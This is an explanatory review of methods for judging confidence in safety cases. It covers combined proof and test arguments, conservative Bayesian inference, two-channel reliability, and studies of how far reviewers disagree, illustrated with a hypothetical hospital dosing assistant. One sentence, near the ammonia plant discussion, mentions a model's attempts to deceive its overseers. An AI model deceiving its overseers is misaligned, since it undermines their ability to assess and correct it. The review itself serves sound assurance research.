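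They separate two sources of doubt about a leg. One is that the evidence is limited, so the claim might be false even if all the assumptions are right. The other is that an assumption might be wrong. If e is the first doubt and s the second, and one pessimistically treats the claim as false whenever an assumption is wrong, the total doubt is:

e(1 − s) + s

If a reactor's protection system passes 4,603 tests without a failure, an assessor can be 99% confident that it will fail less than once in a thousand demands (occasions when it has to act). But this holds only if the tests represent real demands. An assessor who is 99% sure that they do has a total doubt of about 2%, of which 1% remains from the test results and 1% is about whether the tests are representative. More testing reduces only the first part, so it can't bring the total below 1%.

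Combining a proof and a test that rest on different assumptions can leave less doubt than either alone. Suppose the proof gives 90% confidence, because there is a 10% chance that the specification is wrong. Suppose the test gives 81%, because its evidence and its assumptions each carry a 10% doubt. If the two sets of assumptions are independent, the proof and the test together give 98.1%.

Bloomfield and Littlewood do not expect the two sets of assumptions to be independent. If the testers have misjudged how people use a system, whoever wrote the specification may have misjudged it too. If there is a 5% chance that both sets are wrong, the same formula gives a combined confidence of 94.5%. If they are always wrong together, it gives 90%, no better than the proof alone. As a warning about relying on diversity, the paper cites research on measurements of physical constants such as the speed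 of light. For more than a century, physicists were overconfident about the accuracy of these measurements, even though the measurements came from many different laboratories.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a fuller model of a proof and a test. The proof relies on a correct specification and the test on a correct oracle, the means of judging whether each output is right. In one example, the proof or the test alone leaves a doubt of 12%, and both together leave 4.5%. This example is favourable because it assumes a 10% chance that the specification and the oracle are both wrong, compared with 17.5% if their errors were independent. In another example, where the specification and the oracle tend to be wrong together, adding a successful proof to clean tests reduces the doubt only from 7.4% to 6.2%.

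### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright also found cases where a second leg lowers confidence, even though its result would have raised confidence by itself. In one, an assessor starts 80% confident. A successful proof alone would raise this to 96.6%, and 10,006 clean tests alone would raise it to 99.96%. With both, the assessor is only 96.7% confident.

A simpler invented example shows how this can happen. Imagine 1,000 hospital assistants that are meant to follow their hospital's dosing table:

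- 90 follow the table exactly and are safe.
- 700 depart from it in harmless ways, such as rounding, and are also safe.
- 200 depart from it dangerously.
- 10 follow the table exactly, but the table itself contains a dangerous error.

Before any checks, an assistant chosen at random from the 1,000 has a 79% chance of being safe. Testers then compare each assistant's answers with its hospital's table, ignore harmless departures, and catch all 200 assistants that depart from it dangerously. Of the 800 that pass, 790 are safe, so confidence that a passing assistant is safe rises to 98.75%.

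The hospital then runs a strict audit, which fails an assistant for any departure from the table. Only 100 assistants pass, and 10 of them are the dangerous ones with the wrong table, so confidence in an assistant that has passed both checks falls to 90%. Yet if the hospital had run only the audit, a pass would have raised confidence from 79% to 90%.

After an assistant passes the tests, passing the audit as well makes it more likely to be dangerous, because all 10 of the remaining dangerous assistants match their dosing table perfectly, compared with 90 of the 790 safe ones. An assistant that passed the tests but failed the audit would certainly be safe, since it would be one of the other 700 safe ones. This is not a reason to skip the audit. After a pass, the hospital should check the dosing table, because the test and audit results both depend on it.

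The assessor in Littlewood and Wright's example reasons the same way, believing that fewer than 1% of systems would pass a proof against a correct specification but that any system would pass against a wrong one. A pass therefore makes a wrong specification much more likely. The assessor also believes that a wrong specification usually comes with a wrong oracle, which would make the clean tests worthless. The successful proof raises the probability of a wrong oracle from 0.04% to 3.7%.

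Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this happens with real experts and systems. They found the example by a computer search, and some of its numbers look unrealistic, including the assessor's initial near certainty that the specification is correct. The example also makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that any system tested against a wrong specification will pass. But it shows that an additional favourable result does not have to increase confidence.

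### Conservative Bayesian inference

The calculation for the hospital assumed that the fault would show in exactly 1% of trials. A real reviewer would not know this rate, and a full Bayesian analysis would need a probability for every possible failure rate, which few experts can supply. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one or two beliefs from an expert. It then uses the most pessimistic answer given by any set of probabilities consistent with those beliefs.

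*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) considers an expert who is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 2,000 demands. The expert says nothing about the other 1%, which in the worst case is the chance that the system always fails. Before any testing, the expert therefore has to plan for one failure in about 95 demands.

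A single clean trial rules out a system that always fails. After that, the worst case is a system that fails often enough to do damage but rarely enough that it could plausibly have passed every trial so far. After 50 clean trials, the expert can plan for one failure in about 1,750 demands, and after 1,000 clean trials, for one in about 1,980.

The starting confidence soon stops mattering much once testing begins. An expert who was only 90% confident would have to plan for one failure in 10 demands before testing, but for one in about 1,860 after 1,000 clean trials. The original figure of one in 2,000 matters much more, because no amount of testing can bring the estimated failure rate below it. The expert expressed no belief about lower rates, so the method pessimistically assumes they are impossible.

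To get past this limit, the expert can add a probability that the system has no faults at all. Suppose the expert who was 90% confident puts this probability at 10%. After 1,000 clean trials, the figure to plan for is one failure in about 2,270 demands. If the probability is 50%, the figure falls to one in about 5,400, and if it is 90%, to less than one in 25,000. Testing can strengthen a belief that the system has no faults, but the belief must first come from something else, such as a simple design or a proof. Bishop and colleagues think that experts would find it easier to judge whether a simple system has no faults than to estimate a tiny failure rate for a complicated one. Nobody could credibly claim that a large language model has no faults, so this method can't be used for one.

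*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a version of the method to derive pessimistic limits that allow for the possibility that the trials aren't independent. A hospital that suspected its 300 questions were really 30 situations reworded could include that suspicion in the calculation.

### A backup that may be perfect

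A developer who cannot claim that the main system is fault-free may be able to claim it for a simple backup. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain has two systems that can each shut down the reactor without the other. The primary one runs about 100,000 lines of code, and the secondary one is much simpler and does not depend on software.

Multiplying the failure rates of two systems usually gives the wrong rate for both failing together, because a demand that is hard for one may be hard for the other. Two systems that each fail once in a thousand demands, for example, may fail together more often than once in a million. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found that multiplication is legitimate when one system is simple and its failure rate is replaced with the probability that it is not perfect. "Perfect" here means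 that it will never have a critical failure, however long it runs.

Call the complex system A and the simple one B. The pair can fail only on a demand where A fails, and only if B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume pessimistically that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The chance that both fail on a random demand is then no more than:

P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

Whether B is perfect does not change from one demand to the next. If the probability that A fails on a demand and the probability that B is imperfect are both known, A's failure on a particular demand gives no information about whether B is perfect, so the two probabilities can be multiplied without adding a covariance term. A's probability of failure comes from testing, which Littlewood and Rushby think can establish it down to about one in 10,000. Most of the evidence about whether B is perfect comes from verification,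 such as a proof combined with close analysis of the design.

Nobody knows either probability, so assessors have to estimate them. The result depends on the assumption that an assessor's beliefs about A and B are independent. This can easily be false, because an assessor who sees A fail a test may wonder whether the engineers understood the requirements, and so lose confidence in B as well.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C that A and B share a fault, such as a mistake in the requirements. They assume that the pair always fails if such a fault exists, and that C accounts for all the dependence between the assessor's beliefs. The limit becomes:

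C + (1 − C) × P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

Their example uses one in 100,000 for C, one in 1,000 for A's failure rate and one in 100 for the chance that B is imperfect. The total is about 2 in 100,000, and half of it comes from C. If both A and B improved to one in 10,000, their product would be one in 100 million, but the total would still be slightly above one in 100,000. Better tests and proofs cannot reduce the total below C, because C represents doubts about what both systems were asked to do.

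A related result avoids the assumption of independence, but the assessor's doubts about A and B add up. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that A fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and 90% confident that B's chance of being imperfect is below one in 10,000. The assessor can then be at least 85% confident that the pair fails less than once in 100 million demands. Littlewood and Rushby summarise the rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". The claim is very strong, but 15% doubt would be far too high for a nuclear plant.

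The hospital could use the same design. The assistant would be A, and B would be a short program that blocks any dose above a fixed maximum. The program could plausibly be perfect at that job, but it would do nothing about allergies, so the limit would apply only to overdoses. If the assistant and the program both took their figures from the same dosing table, an error in the table would belong in C.

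### How much depends on the reviewer

Each of these methods starts from a probability that somebody chose. The hospital's reviewer was 90% confident in the argument, but another competent reviewer might have said 70% or 99%. The table shows how this changes the result:

| Confidence from the argument | After 300 clean trials, if the fault would show in 1% of trials | After 300 clean trials, if it has an even chance of never showing | Ceiling in the second case |
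|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 97.9% | 81.6% | 82.4% |
| 90% | 99.5% | 94.5% | 94.7% |
| 99% | 99.95% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

If the tests can trigger the fault, a little more testing can resolve the disagreement. The reviewer who started at 70% confidence would need about 135 more clean trials to become as confident as the one who started at 90%.

If the fault may be untestable, more trials will not make the reviewers agree. Unlimited clean testing can at most double the odds that the fault is absent. A reviewer who starts at 70%, or odds of 7 to 3, can therefore reach only 14 to 3, or 82.4%. That leaves a doubt of almost 18%, about 35 times the 0.5% left for the reviewer who started at 99%. Their remaining disagreement is about the argument, and only work on the argument or new kinds of evidence can settle it.

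Bishop and colleagues describe a disagreement of this kind at Sizewell B. The original target for the software-based system was no more than one failure in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported it. An extensive review of the plant's wider safety case then showed that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the other, simpler system could support a stronger claim. Regulators accepted this less demanding target. Statistical testing supported it with high confidence, but only after they had licensed the reactor.

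Two methods can give the starting probability a firmer basis. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (*Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*) base it on how earlier, similar systems performed in service. Bloomfield and Rushby (*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, 2025) calculate it from the way an argument divides its main claim into smaller ones, although other researchers object to such scores. Someone still has to judge which earlier systems are similar enough to count in the first method, and how far to believe each smaller claim in the second.

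Expert assessments may also be too optimistic. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where a costly assessment made before operation was badly wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, calls analyses that support very low accident probabilities "so often wrong". Conservative Bayesian inference doesn't protect against this, because it uses pessimistic assumptions only for what the expert leaves unstated and treats the expert's stated claims as correct. If an expert claims 99% confidence and should have claimed 70%, the result is no longer conservative.

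A hospital with only one reviewer can at least repeat the calculation with other starting values. If it would deploy the assistant at either 82% or 99.5% confidence, the choice of reviewer does not affect the decision. If it would deploy only at 99.5%, the decision depends on who reviewed the argument, even after 300 clean trials.

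## How far reviewers of the same argument disagree

Reviewers can all err in the same direction, which is bias, or differ from one another, which is variability. Suppose the evidence for the assistant justifies 80% confidence. Three reviewers who answer 93%, 95% and 97% nearly agree, but all are overconfident. Three others who answer 65%, 80% and 95% are right on average, but a hospital's decision could depend on which of them it hired. If the hospital hires one reviewer and hears 95%, it cannot tell which group that reviewer came from.

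A second review would reveal some of the variability but not the bias. Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research papers, points out that two evaluators' scores may match because they share a prejudice or misread a paper in the same way. Confirmation bias can also affect every reviewer. To measure bias, researchers must compare the reviews with an independent answer, such as a list of known faults or a record of what happened after deployment. Such answers are rare for safety cases, so the studies below mostly measure variability.

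### Two reviewers and three safety cases

*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) examined how common bad reasoning is in real safety cases. Two members of the team separately read three industrial cases, marked each piece of reasoning they thought was faulty and noted why. They then combined their notes and agreed on which criticisms were right.

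One case supported a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly closer together vertically, and the reviewers read nine pages of diagrams of its argument. Another, 22 pages long, argued that a Swiss clay formation could safely hold radioactive waste for at least ten million years. The last was a preliminary study for a safety case covering all of Europe's airspace, and the reviewers read two pages of diagrams from it.

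| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Distinct fallacies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft separation | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

The two reviewers of the aircraft separation case made 15 and 18 findings, but only four were common to both. Each reviewer also found two places where the wording was ambiguous or misleading, and none of these overlapped.

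In the waste case, A marked three fallacies and B none. They later agreed that one of the three was acceptable reasoning, so the table lists two. One of A's criticisms was that experts had chosen which uncertainties to study, but the case did not mention any they had considered and rejected. Both reviewers still thought the waste case was the most convincing of the three cases.

The two reviewers agreed most on the whole-airspace case. Both noticed that its argument for the safety of the whole relied on the safety of each region and left out what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region.

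This is direct evidence about safety cases, but there is little of it. Greenwell and colleagues used only two reviewers. They wanted a fuller list of fallacies and had not set out to measure agreement. Neither reviewer needed expert knowledge of the systems, and both examined the form of the arguments without judging whether the systems were safe.

### Estimating what both reviewers missed

The overlap between two reviewers' lists can give an estimate of how many fallacies both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

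In the aircraft separation case, B found 4 of A's 15 fallacies, or about 27%. If B found the same share of all the fallacies in the argument, then B's 18 are about 27% of the total:

15 × 18 / 4 = 67.5

By this estimate the argument contains about 68 fallacies, and the two reviewers together missed 39 of them.

The estimate is unreliable, because it depends heavily on how the reviewers marked repeats. The argument used one faulty inference 15 times. B marked it every time, whereas A marked the first few and then ignored the rest. From the published counts, A must have marked four, and these four are the whole overlap between the two reviewers. Other ways of counting the repeats give very different totals:

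| How the repeated inference counts | A | B | Both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the reviewers marked it | 15 | 18 | 4 | 68 |
| If A had marked it every time | 26 | 18 | 15 | 31 |
| As one fallacy | 12 | 4 | 1 | 48 |
| Leaving out its whole category | 10 | 3 | 0 | None (division by zero) |

If A had marked every repeat, the estimate would be 31, and the reviewers would seem to have found nearly everything. Because A stopped marking repeats, the estimate is more than twice that, although A understood the argument equally well either way.

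The method also assumes that all fallacies are equally easy to find. If some are obvious and others obscure, both reviewers will tend to find the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

The lack of overlap is a firmer result than any of these totals. Apart from the repeated inference, the reviewers found 14 fallacies in the aircraft separation case and shared none of them.

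### Rating the same doubts

Reviewers who separately look for doubts about an argument may differ only because they noticed different things. A simpler test of disagreement is to give them the same list of doubts and ask how good each one is.

Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, used a language model to generate roughly 170 defeaters for two industrial cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. Two reviewers rated three parts of each defeater: what the flaw was, where in the argument it lay and why it mattered. A part scored 0 if it was missing or unusable, 1 if it was generic and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. One defeater was that a "black box" radar system might not keep a safe distance from other cars. It scored 1 for a vague description of the flaw, 0 for location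 because it didn't identify a particular claim, and 2 for a clear reason.

Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, measured the agreement between the two reviewers with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance:

| Part of the defeater | Cruise control | CERN |
|---|---|---|
| What the flaw is | 0.38 | 0.17 |
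| Where it lies | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Why it matters | −0.02 | 0.15 |

The formula is:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For the "why" ratings of the cruise control defeaters, the reviewers agreed on 42 out of 75, so the observed agreement is 0.56. The expected agreement depends on how often each reviewer used each rating:

| Rating | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 |
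|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 19 | 24 |
| 2 | 55 | 50 |

If the reviewers had assigned these ratings at random, they would both have given a 2 with probability (55/75) × (50/75), or 0.489. They would both have given a 1 with probability 0.081, and they would almost never have both given a 0. The expected agreement is therefore 0.570, and kappa is (0.560 − 0.570) / (1 − 0.570), or −0.02, which means the reviewers agreed slightly less often than expected by chance.

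Kappa tends to be low when one rating dominates, because chance agreement is high. Suppose two reviewers each give a 2 to 90% of defeaters and a 1 to the rest. They would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1²), so if they agree 85% of the time, kappa is only 0.17. If they used the two ratings equally often, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had scientists judge individual criticisms from reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. Pairs of scientists agreed on whether a criticism was correct 85.8% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.28 because they considered most criticisms correct. They agreed on whether a criticism came with enough evidence 88.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.12.

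A low kappa alone therefore does not prove that reviewers disagree much. The cruise control reviewers did disagree often, giving different "why" ratings to 33 of the 75 defeaters. Each reviewer gave only one 0, so at least 31 of those disagreements were between a 1 and a 2. Those were about whether the defeater's reason was specific enough, which is a smaller matter than whether it gave a reason at all.

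Rohlinger and colleagues also report kappas as low as −0.50, but only for a subset of mostly defeaters that the reviewers had disagreed on, so those figures are weak evidence of how much reviewers agree in general.

The ratings also do not show whether a doubt was justified, since a well-written defeater can be mistaken. Viger and colleagues asked the developers of the two cases which defeaters were justified, and they confirmed 25% as reasonable doubts or real errors.

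### Seven teams and one chemical plant

Disagreement can be much larger when experts have to supply numbers. In the ASSURANCE project, which ran from 1998 to 2001, seven European teams separately analysed the risks of the same ammonia storage plant. They worked from the same documents, could visit the site once and shared the answers to their questions. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues compared the results in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (2002).

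All seven teams identified the most important hazards. Six of them also estimated how often each of 11 accidents would happen, and some of their figures differed by a factor of more than 10,000. For the rupture of one ten-inch pipe, the estimates ranged from once in 2,500 years to once in 50 million years.

Much of the gap came from different assumptions about what the teams were analysing. For another pipe, the teams considered lengths ranging from 10 to 1,000 metres. Only some teams allowed for parts of the plant being in use only some of the time. The coordinators then fixed the pipe lengths, hours of use and number of deliveries, and the teams recalculated. After this, the highest estimate for the ten-inch pipe was only about six times the lowest.

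Recalculating with shared assumptions did not narrow the range of estimates for every accident. Afterwards, the highest and lowest estimates were within a factor of 100 for seven of the 11 accidents. For the rupture of a truck's tank, the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest grew from about 150 to more than 3,000. For a truck coming loose from the arm that unloads it, the highest estimate was still 14,000 times the lowest. The team with the highest figure had split this accident into four possible causes, but published failure rates existed for only one. It had to guess the rates for the other three, and those guesses dominated its estimate.

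These differences would matter to a town planner. One team estimated that if one of the plant's pressurised tanks burst, the ammonia could reach a concentration lethal to 1% of people as far as 570 metres away. Another team estimated 3,800 metres.

Lauridsen and colleagues mention an earlier European exercise on system reliability, in which the teams' error ranges were significantly narrower than the spread between their estimates. A planner relying on one team's margin of error would therefore have underestimated how far the teams disagreed.

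The six teams that calculated the risk to the surrounding population did agree that it was too high. The Dutch limit they used allows an accident that kills ten or more people at most once in 100,000 years. At that frequency, the teams' estimated death tolls ranged from 20 to 2,000, all above ten. But the coordinators had invented a dense population near the plant to make differences between the teams easier to see. With fewer people nearby, some estimates might have fallen below ten while others stayed above it, in which case the teams would have disagreed about whether the risk was acceptable.

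These teams produced their own analyses, whereas a safety case reviewer starts from the developer's figures and assumptions. This should make reviewers agree more, though it may also give them the same bias if they accept those figures too easily. Guessed probabilities are probably a bigger problem for AI, since published failure rates exist for many kinds of pipe but not for a model's attempts to deceive its overseers.

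### Opposite verdicts on the same work

None of these studies involved reviewers deciding whether to accept or reject the same safety case, so they do not show how often competent reviewers would reach opposite decisions. Academic conferences provide some evidence from a different kind of real decision, whether to accept a paper.

In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, randomly selected about 10% of the submitted papers and sent a copy of each to a separate committee. The committees did not know about the experiment. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 882 papers.

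The committees reached opposite recommendations on 203 papers, or 23%. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35%, so kappa is about 0.34. The 23% slightly understates the disagreement because it counts 118 papers that were withdrawn after their authors saw the first reviews as agreements. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 27%.

In one experiment, two committees reviewed the same papers, and one rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) discusses a similar experiment from 2014, in which the committees also agreed on only about half of the papers they accepted.

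On 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite conclusions even though each was unanimous, so agreement within a committee did not guarantee a reliable verdict. A hospital that got a unanimous answer from a panel of three reviewers could still have received the opposite answer from another panel.

The 23% figure does not carry over to safety cases. NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of its submissions, and its reviewers judge how new and interesting a paper is as well as whether it is correct. A reviewer of a safety case has no quota to fill and may spend months on one argument. The NeurIPS committees also flagged papers with ethical concerns that needed a specialist's attention, which is closer to looking for a serious defeater. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. That overlap is very low, although random flagging would have produced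 an overlap of less than one paper on average.

### Where the differences come from

Ambiguous wording is one common cause of disagreement. The ammonia teams were all asked to model a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, but they modelled different accidents. Some assumed that the whole tank vanished at once and released everything into the air. Others assumed that the inner steel tank broke but the concrete wall around it held the liquid, and one team assumed that part of the roof failed. Google DeepMind's safety case did not define "severe harm", so its reviewers had to choose a threshold, and they chose $1 billion. With a threshold of $100 million, Knight Capital's loss would have counted as a second exception to the rule that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm.

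Reviewers may also make different assumptions about the system and its setting. One reviewer might treat the hospital's assistant as a program that drafts advice, while another might include the pharmacist, the staff rota and the drug database. Only the second would ask what happens on Sunday nights. The ammonia teams' different pipe lengths show how much this choice can affect a numerical result.

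Background knowledge affects what reviewers notice. In the aircraft separation case, reviewer A found five kinds of fallacy and reviewer B found three. Greenwell and colleagues suggest this may be because A had more experience of logic. The more experienced reviewers of DeepMind's case also spotted its problems more readily. A reviewer who knows logic may see that a conclusion does not follow, while a pharmacist may see that a premise is false, and each could miss the other's objection.

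Reviewers who agree on the facts may still apply different standards of proof. In two cases at NeurIPS, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was "fatal". According to Gouk and Shah, in *Mitigating Subjectivity in Peer Review via Artificial Intelligence*, reviewers also weight the same criteria differently when they combine them into an overall recommendation. Two reviewers of the hospital's case might agree that the pharmacist will miss some errors, but one might accept this with close monitoring while the other rejects the case. The dispute over whether every step should be deductive would divide reviewers in the same way.

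Reviewers also differ in how much effort they put in. A's decision to stop marking repeats was a sensible way to save time, but it changed the count. Lauridsen and colleagues similarly say that analysts simplify their work to different degrees because they have limited time and money.

There is less evidence about incentives, because none of these studies compared reviewers who worked for a developer with reviewers who worked for a regulator. Incentives would probably bias reviewers in the same direction if they all had the same employer, and make them disagree more if they did not. If the developer chooses and pays every reviewer, they may agree closely because they are all too lenient. An outside reviewer who disagreed with them would make the process look less consistent, even if that reviewer's judgement were better.

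### Extra coverage and arbitrary verdicts

Some of this variation is useful, because when two reviewers find different real flaws, the developer can fix both. In Kim and colleagues' study, two human reviewers of the same paper mostly made different but correct criticisms. The second reviewer raised only 25.8% of the first reviewer's criticisms, although the two commented on the same part of the paper more often than that. The scientists judged that 92% of the criticisms from the best-rated human reviewer of each paper were correct, as were 79% of those from the worst-rated.

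People and language models can complement each other in the same way. In a talk about the AI-generated defeaters, Viger (2025) described a study in which eight practitioners used the model while working on assurance cases. About 23% of the defeaters came only from the practitioners and about 30% only from the model.

But differences in coverage can also make a verdict arbitrary if only one review counts. Suppose the hospital's safety case has one serious flaw, every competent reviewer would reject the case after noticing it, and each has a 60% chance of noticing it. Two reviewers working independently will reach opposite verdicts 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), even though they have the same standards. If the hospital hires only one, it has a 40% chance of accepting the flawed case, which falls to 16% if it hires both and combines their findings.

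Combining findings does not settle a disagreement about standards. Both reviewers may know that the pharmacist misses one dangerous draft in twenty and still disagree about whether that is safe enough. There is no further flaw to find, so the hospital has to decide how much risk to accept. Otherwise, the answer will depend on which reviewer it asked.

The hospital can show each reviewer the other's findings to tell which kind of disagreement it has. Greenwell and colleagues did this when they combined their notes. The two reviewers agreed on a single list of fallacies, so most of their differences were about what each had noticed.

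After their decisions were final, the NeurIPS organisers similarly showed the senior reviewers of the 203 disputed papers what the other committee had written, and received responses about 99 of the papers. In 48% of responses, the reviewer said that the paper was borderline and that there was no real disagreement. In 45%, the reviewer stood by the original decision, and in 7%, the reviewer thought the other committee had been right. Some disputes involved a missed flaw, such as an incorrect proof. But many papers were close enough to the acceptance threshold that a slightly more generous committee would have accepted them, and a longer list of flaws would not have shown which decision was correct.

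## What makes reviews more consistent, and at what cost

The hospital benefits when its reviewers each find a different real flaw, but not when they disagree only because they interpret the scope of the case differently. Most methods for making reviews more consistent affect both kinds of difference.

### Lists of what can go wrong

Reviewers of a long safety case can use up their time just finding the argument. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who struggle to follow such a case may comment mainly on its presentation. The standard for Goal Structuring Notation, a widely used way of drawing safety cases as diagrams, sets out four steps for a review. Reviewers find the argument, check its form (for circular reasoning, say, or claims with nothing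 beneath them), check that it is complete and clear enough to judge, and only then look for defeaters.

For the last step, researchers have drawn up lists. Greenwell and colleagues sorted 18 kinds of fallacy into three groups, according to whether the reasons given are irrelevant, unacceptable or insufficient. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, studied six safety arguments from ten papers and added six categories of defeater to the fallacies. The hospital's case could have a defeater in each:

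- Context: the hospital starts using the assistant on a children's ward.
- Evidence: whoever marked the 300 answers could not see the patients' kidney function.
- Requirements: nobody asked the developer to make the assistant consider allergies.
- Structure: the assistant and the pharmacist rely on the same dosing table.
- Adversaries: someone tampers with the drug database.
- Uncertainty: a new drug interacts with an old one in a way nobody has discovered.

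A list like this can remind reviewers to consider problems outside their own field, such as sabotage for a pharmacist or kidney problems for a security expert. It also makes findings easier to compare, though two reviewers may still give the same flaw different names. Graydon points out in *Formal Assurance Arguments* that one bad step can fit the definitions of several fallacies. Gohar and colleagues warn that keeping to fixed categories may make people less creative in thinking of new kinds of defeater. They left user testing to future work.

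*Defeater Cards* standardises how reviewers record a doubt, using 16 criteria from a survey of 46 papers. The paper notes that several published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work". On the card, reviewers record how the system would break and with what effect, which should reduce disputes over whether a doubt is specific enough, like those between the two raters of the cruise control defeaters. Reviewers can also record rejected objections and the reasons for rejecting them, so a later reviewer can reopen one.

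The card's designers demonstrated it on two systems, a drone and a molecular program, but did not test whether it makes reviewers agree. Filling in cards takes time. The designers also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team records minor defeaters and omits serious ones to make its case look robust.

### Giving each reviewer a different job

Experiments with software requirements, the documents that state what a program has to do, provide better evidence on reading aids. Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, report results for 48 graduate students and 18 professional developers, who worked in teams of three. The teams inspected a 24-page document for a water-level monitor and a 31-page document for a car's cruise control. The researchers knew of 42 faults in the first and 26 in the second, none of which they had planted. Each reviewer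 read alone for up to two hours, and the team then met to compile a single list of faults.

Every reviewer received a taxonomy of faults, and some received nothing else. Others also had a checklist of detailed questions, such as whether the document defined all interfaces clearly. The rest had "scenarios", which are step-by-step procedures for finding one class of fault. Each member of a scenario team had a different procedure: one looked for inconsistent data types, one for incorrect functions, and one for missing or ambiguous functions. The table shows the average share of the known faults that a team found:

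| Teams and document | Taxonomy only | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals, water level | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |
| Students, water level | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |

Each figure for the professionals is an average of only two teams, but scenarios did best in all four rows and checklists did worst. Porter and Votta attribute this to checklists giving everyone the same broad task with no method for answering the questions. If the same holds for safety cases, a hospital may gain little by giving every reviewer the same list of fallacies. It would do better to turn parts of the list into procedures and give each reviewer a different one.

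Scenarios helped teams find more faults but did not make their results more consistent. Student teams that read the water-level document with only a taxonomy found between 29% and 50% of its faults, while those with scenarios found between 40% and 74%. Within a scenario team, the reviewers' lists should overlap less than usual because each person looks for something different, so a hospital that judged its reviewers by how well their lists matched would count this as a failure.

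Scenarios leave some faults that no reviewer is assigned to look for. Porter and Votta estimated that their scenarios covered only about half of the faults that the checklist covered. Someone also has to know in advance which kinds of fault need a procedure, which is harder for a new kind of AI system than for a cruise control system.

### Meetings and the Delphi method

The team meetings produced no net gain. Professionals found 5.0% of the known faults for the first time at the meeting, but left out 6.7% that one of them had already found alone. For students, the figures were 3.9% and 7.2%. Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues may talk a reviewer out of a correct finding, or that the reviewer may forget it or be unable to reconstruct it. Their meetings took place a day or two after the reading. In industry the gap is more often a week or two, so the losses may be larger.

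The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case lost some good questions from their first readings in a similar way. A team can prevent this with little effort by keeping everyone's written list. But Porter and Votta counted only real faults, so their figures leave out the benefit of discarding mistaken objections in a meeting. Greenwell and colleagues' two reviewers dropped one such objection, a criticism of the radioactive waste case, when they compared notes. Meetings may be more useful for judging objections that reviewers have already raised than for finding new ones.

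When reviewers estimate a probability, a senior or confident colleague can sway the others. The Delphi method tries to prevent this by keeping estimates anonymous. Each expert gives a number and the reasons for it, a coordinator circulates them without names, and the experts revise their numbers over several rounds. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes applying the method to individual claims in an AI safety case, with language models in place of the experts.

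Suppose the hospital's three reviewers start at 70%, 90% and 99% confidence and all finish at 90%. If the first reviewer moved up after learning that a neonatal pharmacist had written some of the test questions, the rounds cleared up a misunderstanding. But if the reviewer moved only because 90% was in the middle, the hospital has lost a warning that the reviewer still had doubts. Anonymity stops people from deferring to a colleague, but they can still defer to the average, so the hospital should keep the first estimates and the reason for each change.

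### Putting the argument into formal logic

Some researchers want to write safety arguments in symbols so that a program can check whether the conclusion follows. The program gives the same answer whoever runs it, which would end disagreement about validity. Graydon surveyed 20 papers that propose some version of this. Several of the papers claimed benefits, but none provided substantial evidence of them, or even of a problem that formal logic would solve.

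A program can check only the form of an argument. In Graydon's example, a program takes the premises that Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers, and proves that Desert Bank is next to a river. A person sees at once that "bank" has two meanings. The hospital could make the same mistake with the word "checked" if one premise meant that software had compared the dose with a maximum and another meant that a pharmacist had read the draft.

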